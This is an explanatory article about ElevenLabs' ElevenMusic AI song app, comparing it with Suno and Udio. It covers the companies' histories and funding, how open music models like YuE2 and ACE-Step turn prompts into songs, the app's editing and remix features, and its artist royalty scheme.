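# ElevenMusic: the ElevenLabs AI song app and how it compares with Suno and Udio

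## ElevenLabs, Suno and Udio at the April 2026 launch

ElevenMusic is a consumer app and website for making songs with artificial intelligence. A user types a few words about a mood, genre or story, and the app returns a finished track, with vocals unless the user wants an instrumental. ElevenLabs, a London company best known for its lifelike synthetic voice software, released the iPhone app on 1 April 2026. The press presented it as a rival to Suno and Udio, two specialist companies that had been in the same business for about two years.

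### How these services work, in outline

All three services run on a text-to-music model, an AI system that produces audio from a written prompt. Google offered an early one, MusicLM. *Turn ideas into music with MusicLM*, by Yim and Manickavasagam, gives "soulful jazz for a dinner party" as a typical prompt. MusicLM produced two versions, and the user could mark the better one.

Suno also offered songs in pairs. Axios' *Gen AI music app Suno comes out of stealth* (2023) describes a reporter's test of the web app in December 2023. The reporter asked for "a funky song about the craziness of AI hype" and got two 80-second tracks, "Digital Delirium" and "Digital Mirage", with different tunes and lyrics. Users could also write their own lyrics and leave only the style to the model.

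A generation is one song that the model produces. Each one uses the company's computing time, so the services limit generations by the day or the month. One prompt can produce more than one generation, so Suno's free allowance of five prompts a day in 2023 meant ten songs.

A remix starts from a track already in the app. The listener types what to change, such as the genre or tempo, and the model makes a new version. On ElevenMusic, a remix counts toward the daily song limit, just as a new song does.

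### Suno and Udio before April 2026

Suno's four founders, Mikey Shulman, Georg Kucsko, Martin Camacho and Keenan Freyberg, had worked together at Kensho, a financial-data company that S&P Global bought in 2018. They started Suno in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2022. According to *Suno* (Tianshi, 2026), a company profile from the investment firm Contrary, their first idea was software for searching and analysing music libraries, and the song generator began as an after-hours project. Suno's first public release, in April 2023, was Bark, a free model that produced speech and other audio, so Suno, like ElevenLabs, released a speech model before a song generator.

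Suno released an early version of its song generator through a bot on the chat service Discord in mid-2023, then opened a web app that December, in the same week that Microsoft added Suno to its Copilot assistant. An iPhone app followed in July 2024, 21 months before ElevenMusic. By spring 2026 Suno offered a free plan and two paid ones, and had added an editing workstation, a feed of other users' songs and a short-video feature. It released a new flagship model, v5.5, on 26 March, less than a week before the ElevenMusic launch.

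Udio is younger and smaller. David Ding and several other former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in December 2023 and released a free test version on the web on 10 April 2024. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $10 million first funding round, and the musicians will.i.am and Common also invested. At first, users built songs in pieces of about 30 seconds. Paying subscribers could also regenerate a chosen passage within a track. The best-known Udio song was "BBL Drizzy", a parody that Willonius Hatcher made during the 2024 feud between the rappers Drake and Kendrick Lamar.

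In October 2025, Udio settled a copyright lawsuit with Universal Music Group, agreed to rebuild its service on licensed music, and gave users 48 hours to download the songs they had already made. Tianshi describes the result as a move away from generating original songs and towards a service where fans remix existing music. In April 2026, Suno was an open-ended song generator of the kind ElevenLabs was bringing to phones, while Udio was still making this change.

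### ElevenLabs' route from voices to songs

Piotr Dąbkowski, formerly of Google, and Mati Staniszewski, formerly of the data company Palantir, founded ElevenLabs in 2022. The company opened its first product, a text-to-speech tool, to the public in January 2023. It later added voice cloning, dubbing, sound effects, transcription and automated voice agents for customer service. Much of its revenue came from businesses. ElevenLabs (2026) reported annual recurring revenue of more than $330 million at the end of 2025 and credited companies' rapid adoption of its tools.

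ElevenLabs first showed its music model in May 2024, a month after Udio's public debut, by posting sample songs on X. The AI news site The Decoder judged them roughly on par with the output of Suno and Udio and noted that they ran for about three minutes. However, ElevenLabs had chosen the samples, and the public could not try the model for another fifteen months.

ElevenLabs released Eleven Music, a model that people could use through its website, on 5 August 2025. Its press release offered the model to "businesses, creators, artists, and everyday users", and the company promised songs in any genre, with or without vocals and in many languages. Staniszewski spoke of heavy demand from "our enterprise partners and users", and the company planned to build the model into its other tools, including the conversational ones. Eleven Music had licensing agreements at launch, which Suno and Udio had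 lacked when they launched. At this stage, it was a tool on a platform for people who produce audio, and nobody had yet built a consumer app around it.

ElevenLabs next set out to show that established musicians would work with the model. In January 2026 it released The Eleven Album, which featured thirteen artists. eWeek's *Liza Minnelli, Art Garfunkel Join Artists Co-Creating Songs With ElevenLabs AI Tech* (2026) reported the release on January 22, with the tracks available on Spotify and the company's site. Some of the artists generated compositions and wrote over them, while others tried unfamiliar genres or used the model to work faster, according to ElevenLabs' *Introducing The Eleven Album*. KondZilla, a Brazilian act, used elements of Brazilian funk in an English-language trap and R&B track.

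The album was a showcase. Alongside Minnelli and Garfunkel, it featured King Willonius, the same Hatcher who had made "BBL Drizzy" with Udio, and Chris Lyons, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of ElevenLabs' main investors. ElevenLabs described only in general terms which parts of each track came from the model, so the album is better evidence of the company's reach in the music business than of what its software could do on its own.

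ElevenLabs launched the Music Marketplace in March 2026. People who make tracks with the model can publish them there and earn money when others use them. In *Introducing the Music Marketplace in ElevenCreative*, ElevenLabs pitched the catalogue to video makers, marketing teams, game developers and event producers, who buy background music. The marketplace is part of the company's professional platform, not the ElevenMusic app, although the two appeared within weeks of each other.

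### The February 2026 funding round

On 4 February 2026, ElevenLabs announced that it had raised $500 million in a Series D round at a valuation of $11 billion. It said it had raised $781 million in total across five rounds. That is the sum of a $2 million pre-seed round, a $19 million Series A, an $80 million Series B, a $180 million Series C in January 2025 and the new $500 million.

Sequoia Capital led the round, and its partner Andrew Reed joined the board. The sum was far larger than any funding Udio has disclosed, and the valuation was more than four times Suno's $2.45 billion in November 2025. But investors were valuing ElevenLabs as a voice company. ElevenLabs said it would use the money to invest further in its voice agents for businesses and to expand research on conversational models, dubbing and what it calls audio general intelligence. Bloomberg's *AI Startup ElevenLabs More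 Than Triples Valuation to $11 Billion* (2026) also highlighted the agents for customer support, training and sales. Music was listed among the fields the company had already entered, but not among the planned uses of the new money.

Some investors have also backed more than one of the three companies. Andreessen Horowitz led Udio's first round and has invested in ElevenLabs since 2023. Lightspeed Venture Partners, which co-led a round for Suno in 2024, joined the ElevenLabs round in February.

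### Two launches in one month

ElevenMusic was visible on the App Store for several weeks before its formal release, according to *ElevenLabs launches ElevenMusic iOS app, taking on Suno and Udio on mobile*, an article on the trade news site Music Business Worldwide. The listing gave 1 April as the expected release date and used the line "Discover music, create songs". The description below followed the same order, covering playlists and recommendations before the creation tools.

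ElevenMusic went live on Wednesday 1 April 2026. Like an ordinary streaming app, it had charts, new releases and stations for moods such as Focus, Late Night and Cosmic. Users could generate up to seven songs a day for free or pay $9.99 a month for the Pro plan. They could also find other people's songs and remix them with a prompt.

A second, larger launch followed in the week of 30 April. ElevenLabs presented ElevenMusic as a full platform, on the web and on phones, with more than 4,000 independent and emerging artists. ElevenLabs' *Introducing ElevenMusic* describes a system that combines listening, remixing and original creation. The company also released a second album, with eight tracks for users to remix. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform* treats the second launch as the official one and the app of 1 April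 as its forerunner.

The names have caused confusion. The same article dates the first announcement of ElevenMusic to about eight months earlier, when ElevenLabs released the Eleven Music model. The company's own App Store text calls the app "Eleven Music", with a space. AlternativeTo's *ElevenLabs launches ElevenMusic, a new AI music generation platform* distinguishes the two, describing the August 2025 product as the underlying model and the new one as a consumer platform. The distinction also matters for the song total quoted in launch coverage, which counted songs people had made since August 2025 and so belongs to the model, since the app had only just opened.

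### ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative

ElevenLabs also sells music generation through ElevenCreative, its platform for voice, video, sound effects and music. Like ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative can produce a complete song with vocals. The two products run on the same underlying technology, according to *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* (White, 2026), a guide by ElevenMusic's growth lead. ElevenMusic is for musicians, hobbyists and anyone else who wants a song for its own sake, while ElevenCreative is for people who need music to go with something else, such as an advertisement, a podcast or a game. In ElevenCreative, the music sits on a timeline beside the voiceover and captions.

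ElevenMusic and ElevenLabs subscriptions are separate. An ElevenMusic Pro plan adds no credits to an ElevenLabs account, and ElevenLabs credits cannot be used in the app. ElevenMusic users do not need an ElevenLabs account, and the plans on the main ElevenLabs pricing page do not apply to ElevenMusic. White's guide dates from November 2026, but the App Store listing already showed monthly and annual ElevenMusic subscriptions before the April launch.

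The products' features are harder to separate. White lists remixing tracks by a community of independent artists as something only ElevenMusic offers. But when ElevenLabs introduced the Music Marketplace in March, it told creators that other people could use ElevenCreative to remix the tracks they published there. The reliable differences are who each product is for and how people pay for it.

### Why the press wrote "rival"

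Music Business Worldwide used the word "rival" before the app launched, applying it to the Eleven Music model on the day of the model's release in August 2025. The headline was *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals*. Eleven Music made songs from prompts, so it competed with Suno and Udio, which were already known for that. The article emphasized that ElevenLabs had signed licensing deals, while record companies were suing both Suno and Udio. By March 2026 the label had become routine, and Music Business Worldwide's *Having paid $11M to voice creators to date, ElevenLabs launches Music Marketplace* used it in passing.

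ElevenLabs launched the ElevenMusic mobile app in April 2026. Music Business Worldwide wrote that the app brought the company into "more direct competition" with Suno and Udio on mobile, because both already had established consumer apps. AlternativeTo similarly found the full platform closer to Suno and Udio than the model alone had been.

So the claim rested on the kind of product, where people would use it and the licences behind it. None of the three Music Business Worldwide reports compares the companies' audiences, their income from music or the sound of their songs. Suno's app has about 158,000 ratings on the App Store, averaging 4.9 out of 5, while ElevenMusic started in April with none.

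## How a prompt becomes a song and what the user can control

ElevenLabs documents what users can ask its music models for, but not how the models work. On the second point, the help page *What is ElevenMusic?* says only that every track on the platform comes from the company's Music model. The best guide to the process is therefore the designs that other developers have published for their own systems.

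YuE2 is an open song generator from a group of universities and companies that includes the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and *YuE2* (2026) describes its design. ACE-Step 1.5 is another open system, from the companies ACE Studio and StepFun. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains how it divides the work between a planner and a sound generator. The two systems share most of their stages. ElevenLabs' models may well have these stages too, but the company has not confirmed it, so the following account covers only YuE2 and ACE-Step.

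### From text to sound in YuE2 and ACE-Step

Both systems produce stereo sound at 48 kHz, which means 48,000 values a second for each of two channels, or about 17 million values in a three-minute song. To reduce this amount, a separate network called a variational autoencoder learns from recordings how to compress each twenty-fifth of a second of sound into 64 numbers, known as latents, and how to rebuild the sound from them. The song model generates only these latents, at 1,600 numbers a second instead of 96,000, and the autoencoder then turns them into audio.

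Generation begins with the style description and the lyrics, which software converts into numbers that the model can calculate with. Users often type very little, so ACE-Step uses a language model to fill the gaps. It writes out a tempo, key, duration and song structure, and if necessary the lyrics and a fuller description of the sound. The part of the system that makes the audio then gets complete instructions.

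YuE2 can also write a score in ABC, a notation that represents music in ordinary letters and symbols. The score gives the key, tempo, metre, melody, chords and sections, and a musician can read and change it. YuE2 then generates music tokens, one for every 40 milliseconds, so a three-minute song needs 4,500. It chooses each token from 32,768 possibilities, predicting it from the ones before, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The tokens carry musical detail that is awkward to write in a score.

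The latents come next, and they start as random noise. YuE2 uses a method known as flow matching. In training, its developers took the latents of a real recording, z₀, and blended them with noise, ε, in varying proportions:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The blend is the clean recording at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The model learned to use the blend, the text, the score and the tokens to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the music towards the noise. To make a new song, it starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction. Each step updates the whole song at once, so the first verse and the last chorus can influence each other.

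Gong and colleagues sped up ACE-Step by training a version that needs 8 steps instead of 50. It makes a four-minute track in about a second on an A100, a data-centre chip. YuE2 is slower, taking 71 seconds to make a 3.6-minute song on a consumer graphics card, according to M-A-P's download page for the model, *YuE2-3B*.

The YuE2 developers also tested whether writing the score first improves the song. They ran the same model on the same 192 prompts with and without the score stage, and asked experts to compare the results without knowing which was which. The experts preferred the planned song more often, in 49.3% of 211 judgments compared with 34.6% for the unplanned one, and called the rest ties.

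In another experiment, YuE2 wrote two scores for each prompt, using the same lyrics, and the team compared the melody in the finished audio with both. The audio matched its own score at 0.95, on a scale where 1 means identical, but matched the other score at only 0.22. Two songs from the same prompt had little melody in common because the prompt determines the kind of song but leaves much of the rest to chance.

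*Music Circuit* (2026), a study of how music-generation models handle style, points out that in YuE2, style words can affect the score, the music tokens and the final sound. A request for jazz may change the chords as well as add a saxophone.

### Track length

*ElevenMusic*, ElevenLabs' April 2026 presentation of the app, invites users to start with a lyric, a melody or a mood and then refine the structure and the sound. In practice, users decide how long the song is, whether anyone sings, what the words are and what the music sounds like. ElevenLabs' most detailed instructions are for ElevenCreative, which runs on the same technology. The model should therefore respond to a prompt in much the same way in both products, though the menus and limits can differ.

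In ElevenCreative, users can set a fixed song length or choose Auto, which lets the model decide. They can also type a length, such as "60 seconds", into the prompt. In May 2026, ElevenLabs' documentation, *Eleven Music*, listed a range of 3 seconds to 5 minutes for the model. By December, *Music*, ElevenLabs' guide to the ElevenCreative music tool, listed a maximum of 10 minutes. The ElevenMusic app may have a lower maximum than the model.

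The length also affects the lyrics. The model writes enough lyrics to fill the time if the user supplies none; otherwise, it takes the length into account when placing the vocals. The supplied lyrics can conflict with the chosen length. For example, four verses will not fit comfortably into 30 seconds.

Developers who reach the model through ElevenLabs' programming interface can fix the length of every section, or fix only the total length and let the model adjust the sections within it. Letting the model adjust them generally gives better quality and faster results, according to the reference text that AprovanLabs reproduces. For a complicated song, ElevenLabs suggests starting with about 30 seconds and adding sections one by one.

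### Vocals or instrumental

Most prompts produce singing by default. Adding "instrumental only" prevents it, according to *Best practices*, ElevenLabs' prompting guide. Users can also set when the singing starts and stops, with instructions such as "lyrics begin at 15 seconds" or "instrumental only after 1:45". Words like "breathy", "whispered" and "belted" change the delivery. A prompt can also ask for two singers in harmony or an unaccompanied voice.

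The model tends to add more than the user wanted, so a user who wants a sparse arrangement has to ask for one. For a drum loop, ElevenLabs recommends writing "no melody, just drums", which it says keeps other instruments out. It gives similar advice for a song that opens on a single instrument. If the prompt says "start with just a shuffled drum loop", the drums should play alone, but without the word "just" the model adds other instruments.

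### Lyrics

Users can paste in their own lyrics or let the model write them. ElevenLabs lists English, Spanish, German and Japanese among the supported languages, and in ElevenCreative a follow-up such as "make it Japanese" changes the language of a finished song. Developers can mark up the text more precisely in a composition plan, a list of sections that the model generates in order. ElevenLabs' *Composition plans* puts section names in square brackets and performance directions, such as scratching, in braces.

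The model may not sing every word correctly, judging by the problems found in open systems. Gong and colleagues trained one such system, ACE-Step, with a score that penalises skipped words and lyrics sung out of order. They also converted half of the training lyrics written in Chinese, Japanese, Thai and other non-Roman scripts to phonetic spellings, because the model otherwise struggled with rare words. They still list lyric alignment among the things they want to improve.

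The YuE2 team used speech-recognition software to transcribe the songs and measure how often the words were sung wrong. About 8% of the speech sounds were wrong, both in YuE2's songs and in Suno v6's. The software sometimes mishears sung words, so the true rates may be lower. But the team picked the more accurate of two songs for each prompt, which makes the models look more accurate than they are.

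### Style

The user describes the style in writing, and ElevenLabs recommends specifying the genre, mood, instruments, tempo and production era. If the prompt omits one of these, the model makes the most likely choice, which the company describes as "the most average one". A prompt like "upbeat electronic track" would therefore produce something generic, because it leaves nearly everything to the model. ElevenLabs' improved version asks for French house at 122 beats per minute and specifies the samples, bass, kick drum and a rooftop at sunset.

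Studio terms also work in prompts. "Close-mic'd" brings the voice forward, while "plate reverb" puts it in a large, ringing space. Users who do not know the terms can describe a place instead. ElevenLabs gives the example of a song that sounds as if it were recorded in a stairwell. In ElevenCreative, users can also list styles to include or exclude, for the whole song or for one section. For example, they might include hi-hats that fade out and exclude an abrupt ending.

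ElevenLabs' prompting guide is slightly inconsistent about how reliably the model follows a requested key. The company says there that the model follows the tempo accurately and "often captures the intended musical key", which implies that it sometimes misses the key. A few lines later, the company says the model holds tempo and key precisely enough for users to lay another recording on top. Checking the key before adding a recording would catch any mismatch.

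ElevenLabs recommends specific prompts for control, but it also warns that longer prompts do not always produce better-sounding music and suggests using a few evocative words for a more surprising result. Users with a particular song in mind need the detail, though those looking for ideas may do better without it.

A composition plan can hold up to 30 sections, each with its own styles, but the styles of the opening section set the tone and genre for the whole song. A heavy-metal chorus after a folk introduction may therefore sound more like folk than the user intended.

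### One prompt, changed one control at a time

This example uses a request from the prompting guide for a "slow soul ballad, 68 BPM, female vocal", with dry drums, a close microphone and a room without echo. It assumes the user also sets the length to 60 seconds and lets the model write the lyrics. The results are illustrative and come from following the prompt through the stages of the open systems, with some simple arithmetic, rather than from an actual ElevenMusic session.

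A one-minute song at 68 beats a minute has 17 bars of four beats, enough for a short verse and a chorus. A planner like ACE-Step's would choose a key, perhaps A minor, and write about eight lines of lyrics. A model like YuE2 would then write the melody and chords, generate 1,500 music tokens, and turn noise into 96,000 compressed numbers. The decoder would expand those into 5.8 million audio values, and the user would hear a woman singing close to the microphone over slow, dry drums.

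If the user changes only the length, to three minutes, the tempo stays the same and the song has 51 bars, enough for a second verse, a repeated chorus and a bridge. The model has to write more lyrics to fill them.

The user sets the length back to one minute, removes "female vocal" and adds "instrumental only". The song now has no lyrics, and an instrument has to play the melody. The prompt does not name one, so the model might use a piano, an organ or a saxophone. Adding "solo piano melody" would specify the piano.

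Next, the user restores the singer and supplies two lines: "The porch light's burning and the tea's gone cold / You left me nothing but your coat to hold". The lyrics now give the song a subject, but they fill perhaps a quarter of the minute. The model might repeat them, stretch them out or leave a long instrumental passage. A longer lyric or a shorter song would make the result more predictable.

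ElevenLabs illustrates changes in style with what it presents as three versions of the same ballad, with only the production words changed. The first has a dry sound, the second replaces it with a "cavernous plate reverb" and the sound of a gospel room, and the third adds the wobble and crackle of an old record.

ElevenCreative offers new variations of an identical prompt as a feature, so the same words can produce different songs. Swapping "dry" for "reverb" would therefore probably change more than the room sound, and may change the melody. This hardly matters to someone still looking for ideas, but it is a nuisance to someone who likes the verse and wants to fix the chorus.

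### Composer

ElevenLabs released Composer, an editor inside ElevenMusic, on 25 August 2026 to deal with that problem. It divides a song into sections, and the user can regenerate one while the rest "stays untouched", according to ElevenLabs' *Composer*. The user can start with a prompt, lyrics, an existing track or a blank page, and can change each section's style, tempo, energy, instruments, key or length.

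With the soul ballad, the user might keep the verse and regenerate only the chorus. Composer can produce several takes of that chorus for the user to compare. The user can also fix a weak lyric by rewriting the line and regenerating just that section. To rearrange the song, the user can, for instance, swap the bridge, double the chorus, lengthen a section or add an ending.

ElevenLabs' instructions for developers include an example of this kind of edit, in which a developer dislikes the last ten seconds of a one-minute song. The developer asks the model to keep the first 50 seconds and describes a new ending with its own words and styles. The context adherence setting, which is high in the example, appears to control how closely the new part follows the old.

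ACE-Step has a similar function, called repainting, in which a mask marks the part of the song to generate again. With YuE2, the user edits the score instead, and the model generates the whole song again. In tests that changed notes in a chorus, the new audio matched the intended pitch 84% of the time, and about 93% of the unedited melody stayed the same.

An editor that keeps the original audio avoids that drift, but it has to make the new section fit at both ends. Slowing the bridge changes the tempo where the bridge begins and again where it ends. Moving only the chorus to a new key leaves the verses in the old one, which can sound deliberate or wrong. ElevenLabs' announcement includes no measurements of how well edited sections join the rest of the song.

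Composer was also less new than its launch suggested. ElevenLabs had already offered developers a tool for replacing sections, changing lyrics and extending songs. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs adds section-by-section song editing to ElevenMusic* explains that Music v2, the model ElevenLabs released on 26 May, let users select and regenerate a section, and that Composer is a dedicated editor built around that ability.

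### Muse

Muse followed Composer two days later, on 27 August. White describes it as a conversational co-writer that takes the user from an idea to a finished track. A user who doesn't yet know what the song needs can work it out in conversation instead of putting everything in one prompt.

ElevenCreative's editor has a related feature, a text box where users can type requests such as "Make the chorus more energetic" or ask for a guitar solo after the second verse. They can queue several changes, then press Generate to get a new version with all of them. White lists Muse among the features that only ElevenMusic has, so the difference seems to be how much of the songwriting happens in the chat.

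ElevenLabs has not explained how Muse turns a conversation into music, but the YuE2 developers have published an example of their own system doing this. A researcher and a language model turned a Mandarin pop song, "The Last Train", into English jazz in nine steps. At each step, the language model rewrote the score, the lyrics or the style description, and YuE2 generated audio from the result. This produced fourteen versions, including one with a saxophone passage based on "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", and the researcher chose the final one by ear. The developers chose which steps to show, so the example shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

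### Saved styles, voices and uploaded tracks

Musicians usually want the songs on an album to sound related, but separate prompts are a poor way to achieve that. ElevenMusic now has two tools for this, Styles and Vocals (added on 22 July). Styles lets the user create or choose a sound and apply it to later songs, and Vocals does the same for a singing voice, which can come from the user's own tracks or the app's library (Roques, 2026, *ElevenMusic*).

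ElevenCreative offers Finetunes, a feature similar to Styles but more powerful. Users upload their own tracks, and the service trains a personal version of the music model on them in about five to ten minutes. ElevenLabs also supplies ready-made versions for genres ranging from reggaeton to 1970s Cambodian rock. The company markets Finetunes to brands and musicians who cannot get a consistent sound from prompts alone.

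In ElevenMusic, a user can upload a finished track and edit it section by section, or upload a recording as a reference, which guides a new song without becoming part of it. ElevenLabs added References to the app on 23 July. In ElevenCreative, where the feature is called Audio Reference, the upload can last about 30 seconds and must pass a copyright check. It influences the new song's sound, instruments, tempo and mood.

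ElevenLabs warns that results become less reliable when the requested song is very different from the reference recording, such as a rap track based on a jazz recording. The company does not intend the feature for changing a song's genre.

The prompting guide suggests using a melody hummed into a phone as a reference, but it also says the model will match the feel "without copying the notes". The user may therefore get a song with the mood of the humming but a different melody. YuE2 is better for this purpose because it can take a written transcription of an existing melody and perform it in a new style.

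ElevenMusic also gained a tool that separates a finished song into drums, bass, vocals and melody, which helps users who want to keep working on it in other music software. A Sounds section, added on 13 August, produces short samples and loops and lets users set the tempo, key and number of bars.

### Music v2 and v2.5

The app changed models twice between April and December. It launched with the original model, which ElevenLabs now calls Music v1. Music v2 followed on 26 May and, according to ElevenLabs, followed prompts more closely and produced better vocal performances. It could handle fast rap, change genre mid-track and place sound effects inside the music. It was also better at regenerating single sections, which Composer later relied on.

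ElevenLabs released Music v2.5 on 11 September. *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet* (Mulliner, 2026) promises richer melodies, more natural instruments and greater depth, but gives no figures. The controls stayed the same. In ElevenMusic, v2.5 became the default for songs made from a prompt or a reference, and v2 remained available. In December, ElevenCreative still used v2 by default and offered v2.5 in the menu, so the same prompt could go to different models in the two products.

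### How the controls compare with Suno's and Udio's

Suno had section editing before ElevenMusic existed. In March 2026, Suno users could already remake, rewrite, extend and reorder parts of a song, according to Whittaker's guide *Song Editor in Suno v5*. Suno launched Suno Studio, a browser-based workstation for arranging and editing music, in September 2025. ElevenMusic added Composer eleven months later, just after Suno released Studio 2.0.

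Suno released the new version of Studio on 13 August, twelve days before Composer came out. It added support for MIDI, a format that stores notes rather than sound, as well as better stem separation and a trial version of a chat bar. Suno and ElevenLabs both added a way to work by conversation that month. Studio lets experienced producers do more, while Composer works only with the sections of a song and requires less technical knowledge.

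*Suno AI In-Song Editor Guide (v4.5)*, an independent guide with tips for v5.5, recommends replacing short passages because they blend more cleanly with the surrounding music. It also recommends adding missing sections before fixing details. These working rules may apply to similar editors, but they come from one guide and predate Suno's current models.

The apps differ more clearly in how they handle voices. Suno launched its Voices feature in March alongside v5.5. A user sings into a microphone, uploads a recording or picks an earlier song, and Suno generates new songs in that voice. The user must first read a phrase aloud so that the software can compare the speaking voice with the singing voice. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno brings its voice clone tool to iOS and Android* reports that Voices required a desktop computer until 7 August, when Suno brought it to phones and gave free users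 a limited version. ElevenMusic's Vocals also keeps the same singer from song to song, but the singer can be a voice from the library.

Suno released v6, v6-wild and v6-mini on 9 September, two days before ElevenLabs released Music v2.5. Suno had trained v6 from scratch on different data, and it retired its older models the same day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Users could no longer make new songs with v5.5. ElevenLabs kept Music v2 available, which is better for users halfway through a project.

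Suno still makes two versions of each song and records which one the user prefers, so it can learn what people enjoy. Having two versions also helps the user a little, since one may work where the other fails. Composer offers a similar choice for individual verses or choruses.

Udio offered several of these features early, including inpainting (regenerating a single passage), which was available to subscribers in 2024. In October 2026, Roques still listed extending, remixing and segment-by-segment editing among Udio's features. Udio's models have changed less than its rivals'. The last numbered version, v1.5, dates from July 2024, and a variant named v1.5 Allegro followed in March 2025.

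| Control | ElevenMusic | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Underlying model: up to 5 minutes in May 2026, 10 minutes by December | Extend adds sections and Crop removes them | Began with pieces of about 30 seconds, which users extend |
| Voice | April: described in the prompt. Since July: Vocals reuses a voice across songs | Since March: Voices uses the user's own singing. On phones since August | Sung vocals generated from the prompt |
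| Lyrics | Own or generated. Since August: Composer can change them in one section | Own or generated, with rewriting in the Song Editor | Own words or a theme in the prompt |
| Style | April: written description. By December: also saved Styles and References | Written description, with personas for a consistent identity | Written description |
| Changing one section | Since May with Music v2. Since August in Composer | Song Editor, already available in March | Inpainting for subscribers since 2024 |
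| Working by conversation | Muse since August | Chat bar in Studio 2.0, on trial since August | Text prompts for remixing a song |
| Models | April: Music v1. December: v2.5 by default, with v2 available | April: v5.5. December: v6, v6-wild and v6-mini | v1.5 and v1.5 Allegro |

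## Listening to and remixing other people's songs

People can use ElevenMusic without making songs. At launch, the app offered trending tracks, charts, new releases and mood stations such as Energy, Relax and Chill, according to Music Business Worldwide. Visitors to the website can browse and play songs without an account but need a free one to make anything, according to Wieduwilt's *How to Use ElevenMusic*.

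The app also had daily mixes and recommendations that adapt to the listener. A launch-day Product Hunt listing, *ElevenMusic by ElevenLabs*, advertised discovery that "learns what resonates with you", and ElevenLabs says listeners get new music "curated to their taste". The company has not explained what the system learns from. Streaming services generally look at what people play, finish, skip and save, and suggest songs that listeners with similar habits liked. That takes a lot of listening data, and a new app starts with very little. Many ElevenMusic songs began as a written description of genre and mood, which could help the app place a new track on the right station before anybody has played it, but ElevenLabs has not said whether it uses these descriptions.

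The app later added more listening features. The Rundown AI's *Eleven Music at a glance* lists playlists, artist pages and live spaces as well as charts. This overview apparently dates from between the release of Composer in August and that of Music v2.5 in September.

### The 4,000 artists and the second album

When ElevenLabs opened the larger platform on 29 April, it said more than 4,000 artists were "already creating on the platform". Every track uses the company's Music model, according to the ElevenLabs help page, so these are probably not acts bringing their catalogues to a new streaming service. An "artist" may be a working musician who uses the model or a hobbyist who typed a prompt and published the result, and ElevenLabs has not said how many there are of each.

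The number of artists is also a little uncertain. In a separate review of the app, Wieduwilt counted more than 4,000 tracks in the feed. If both figures are right, the average artist had published about one song.

Eleven Album Vol. 2 gave users some professional material to remix. Unlike the first album, which featured famous names, it features songwriters and producers who had worked on major records without becoming famous themselves: Danger Twins, Justin Love, Kes, Lei Swan, Poison Ivory, Stefano and Skye Louise. The executive producer was Roahn "Firstborn" Hylton, a Grammy-nominated producer who has worked with Nicki Minaj and Ariana Grande.

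Hylton told Music Business Worldwide that "real singers performed the vocals". That is hard to reconcile with the help page unless the model made only part of each track, such as the arrangement. ElevenLabs has not said which parts the model made.

The artists on the album contributed to a record that ElevenLabs designed for remixing. The position of the other 4,000 artists is less clear. The Rundown AI refers to "permitted adaptations", which implies some limits, but ElevenLabs did not mention in its launch announcement any way for artists to turn off remixing.

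### One remix from start to finish

Listeners can remix other people's songs, for example to turn a pop song at 90 beats a minute into a faster dance version. According to The AI Musicpreneur's *You can now earn from AI music legally*, a newsletter issue from the day the web version opened, the listener goes to Explore, the feed of published songs, points at a track, presses Remix and asks for a different genre, tempo or mood. The app normally takes 30 to 60 seconds to make a new song, and a remix probably takes about as long.

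The original has 270 beats, which would last two minutes and 15 seconds at 120 beats a minute, so the model must either shorten the song or add 90 beats of new music. Changing the genre is harder. A dance version needs different drums and bass, and perhaps different chords, but the listener presumably still wants to recognise the tune. ElevenLabs has not published any measurements of how much of the melody or the original singing a remix keeps.

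Some changes have their own tools, so the listener doesn't have to describe the whole arrangement. The Rundown AI lists Genreshift, which moves a song to another genre, and Unplugged, which makes an acoustic version.

Remixes counted towards the daily limit, so a free user at launch who made house, disco and techno versions of the same track had four generations left until the next day.

The listener can then publish the remix. First-time publishers fill in an artist name, a short biography and a picture. The track joins the Explore feed and appears on the remixer's artist page, with the remixer credited as its artist. ElevenLabs says its licensed model "prioritizes artist rights, attribution, and community", but it has not described how a remix credits the original artist. The original artist's name might appear beside the remixer's with a link to the first version, or only in the small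 print.

The dance version will probably have to stay in the app, because ElevenMusic now blocks downloads of tracks that "reference other artists' songs", as Mulliner announced on 11 September. Other users can still play it there.

### How artists earn money

At the April launch, ElevenLabs promised that people could earn money by publishing original songs or remixes. In a footnote, it said that earnings depend on listener engagement, eligibility thresholds and the platform's revenue, and referred readers to its royalty terms.

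According to Wieduwilt, in the spring an artist needed a Pro subscription, 11,000 lifetime streams on ElevenMusic and 50 followers to earn money. A song with 100 plays a day would take 110 days to reach 11,000 streams. Wieduwilt's newsletter, The AI Musicpreneur, defends the threshold as a spam filter. It also discloses that ElevenLabs is a partner, and ElevenMusic sponsored the issue. The threshold would discourage spammers, but it also keeps small artists from earning anything at first, and they must pay for Pro before they can qualify.

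Once artists qualify, their payment depends on their share of all the streams on the platform. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

payment = P × s / S

Here P is the money ElevenLabs sets aside for artists, s is the number of plays one artist's songs receive, and S is the number of plays across the whole service. In a hypothetical month with a $10,000 pool and a million plays, an artist with 11,000 plays would receive $110, or one cent a play. If total plays doubled and the pool stayed the same, the same 11,000 plays would bring in $55, so a scheme like this has no fixed rate per stream. At one cent a play, an artist would need 999 plays a month to cover the $9.99 subscription.

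The real rate depends mainly on the size of the pool. ElevenLabs does not appear to have published that size or the total musicians have earned on the app. The Rundown AI describes the royalty programme as optional, with no guarantee of participation or payment, and says ElevenLabs considers verified engagement and the state of the artist's account.

The $11 million in creator payments often mentioned in coverage of ElevenMusic went to people who had contributed to ElevenLabs' voice library, not to musicians. The company uses the figure to show that it can run a payment system, and says it is extending a similar model to music. When launching the Music Marketplace in March, chief executive Mati Staniszewski said that the earning potential for musicians was "just as significant", but this was a forecast made before the app had opened.

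Creators receive at least 25% of the purchase price when someone buys their music on the Marketplace, according to ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace*. That rate does not apply to plays in the ElevenMusic app.

### Whether remixing helps the original artist

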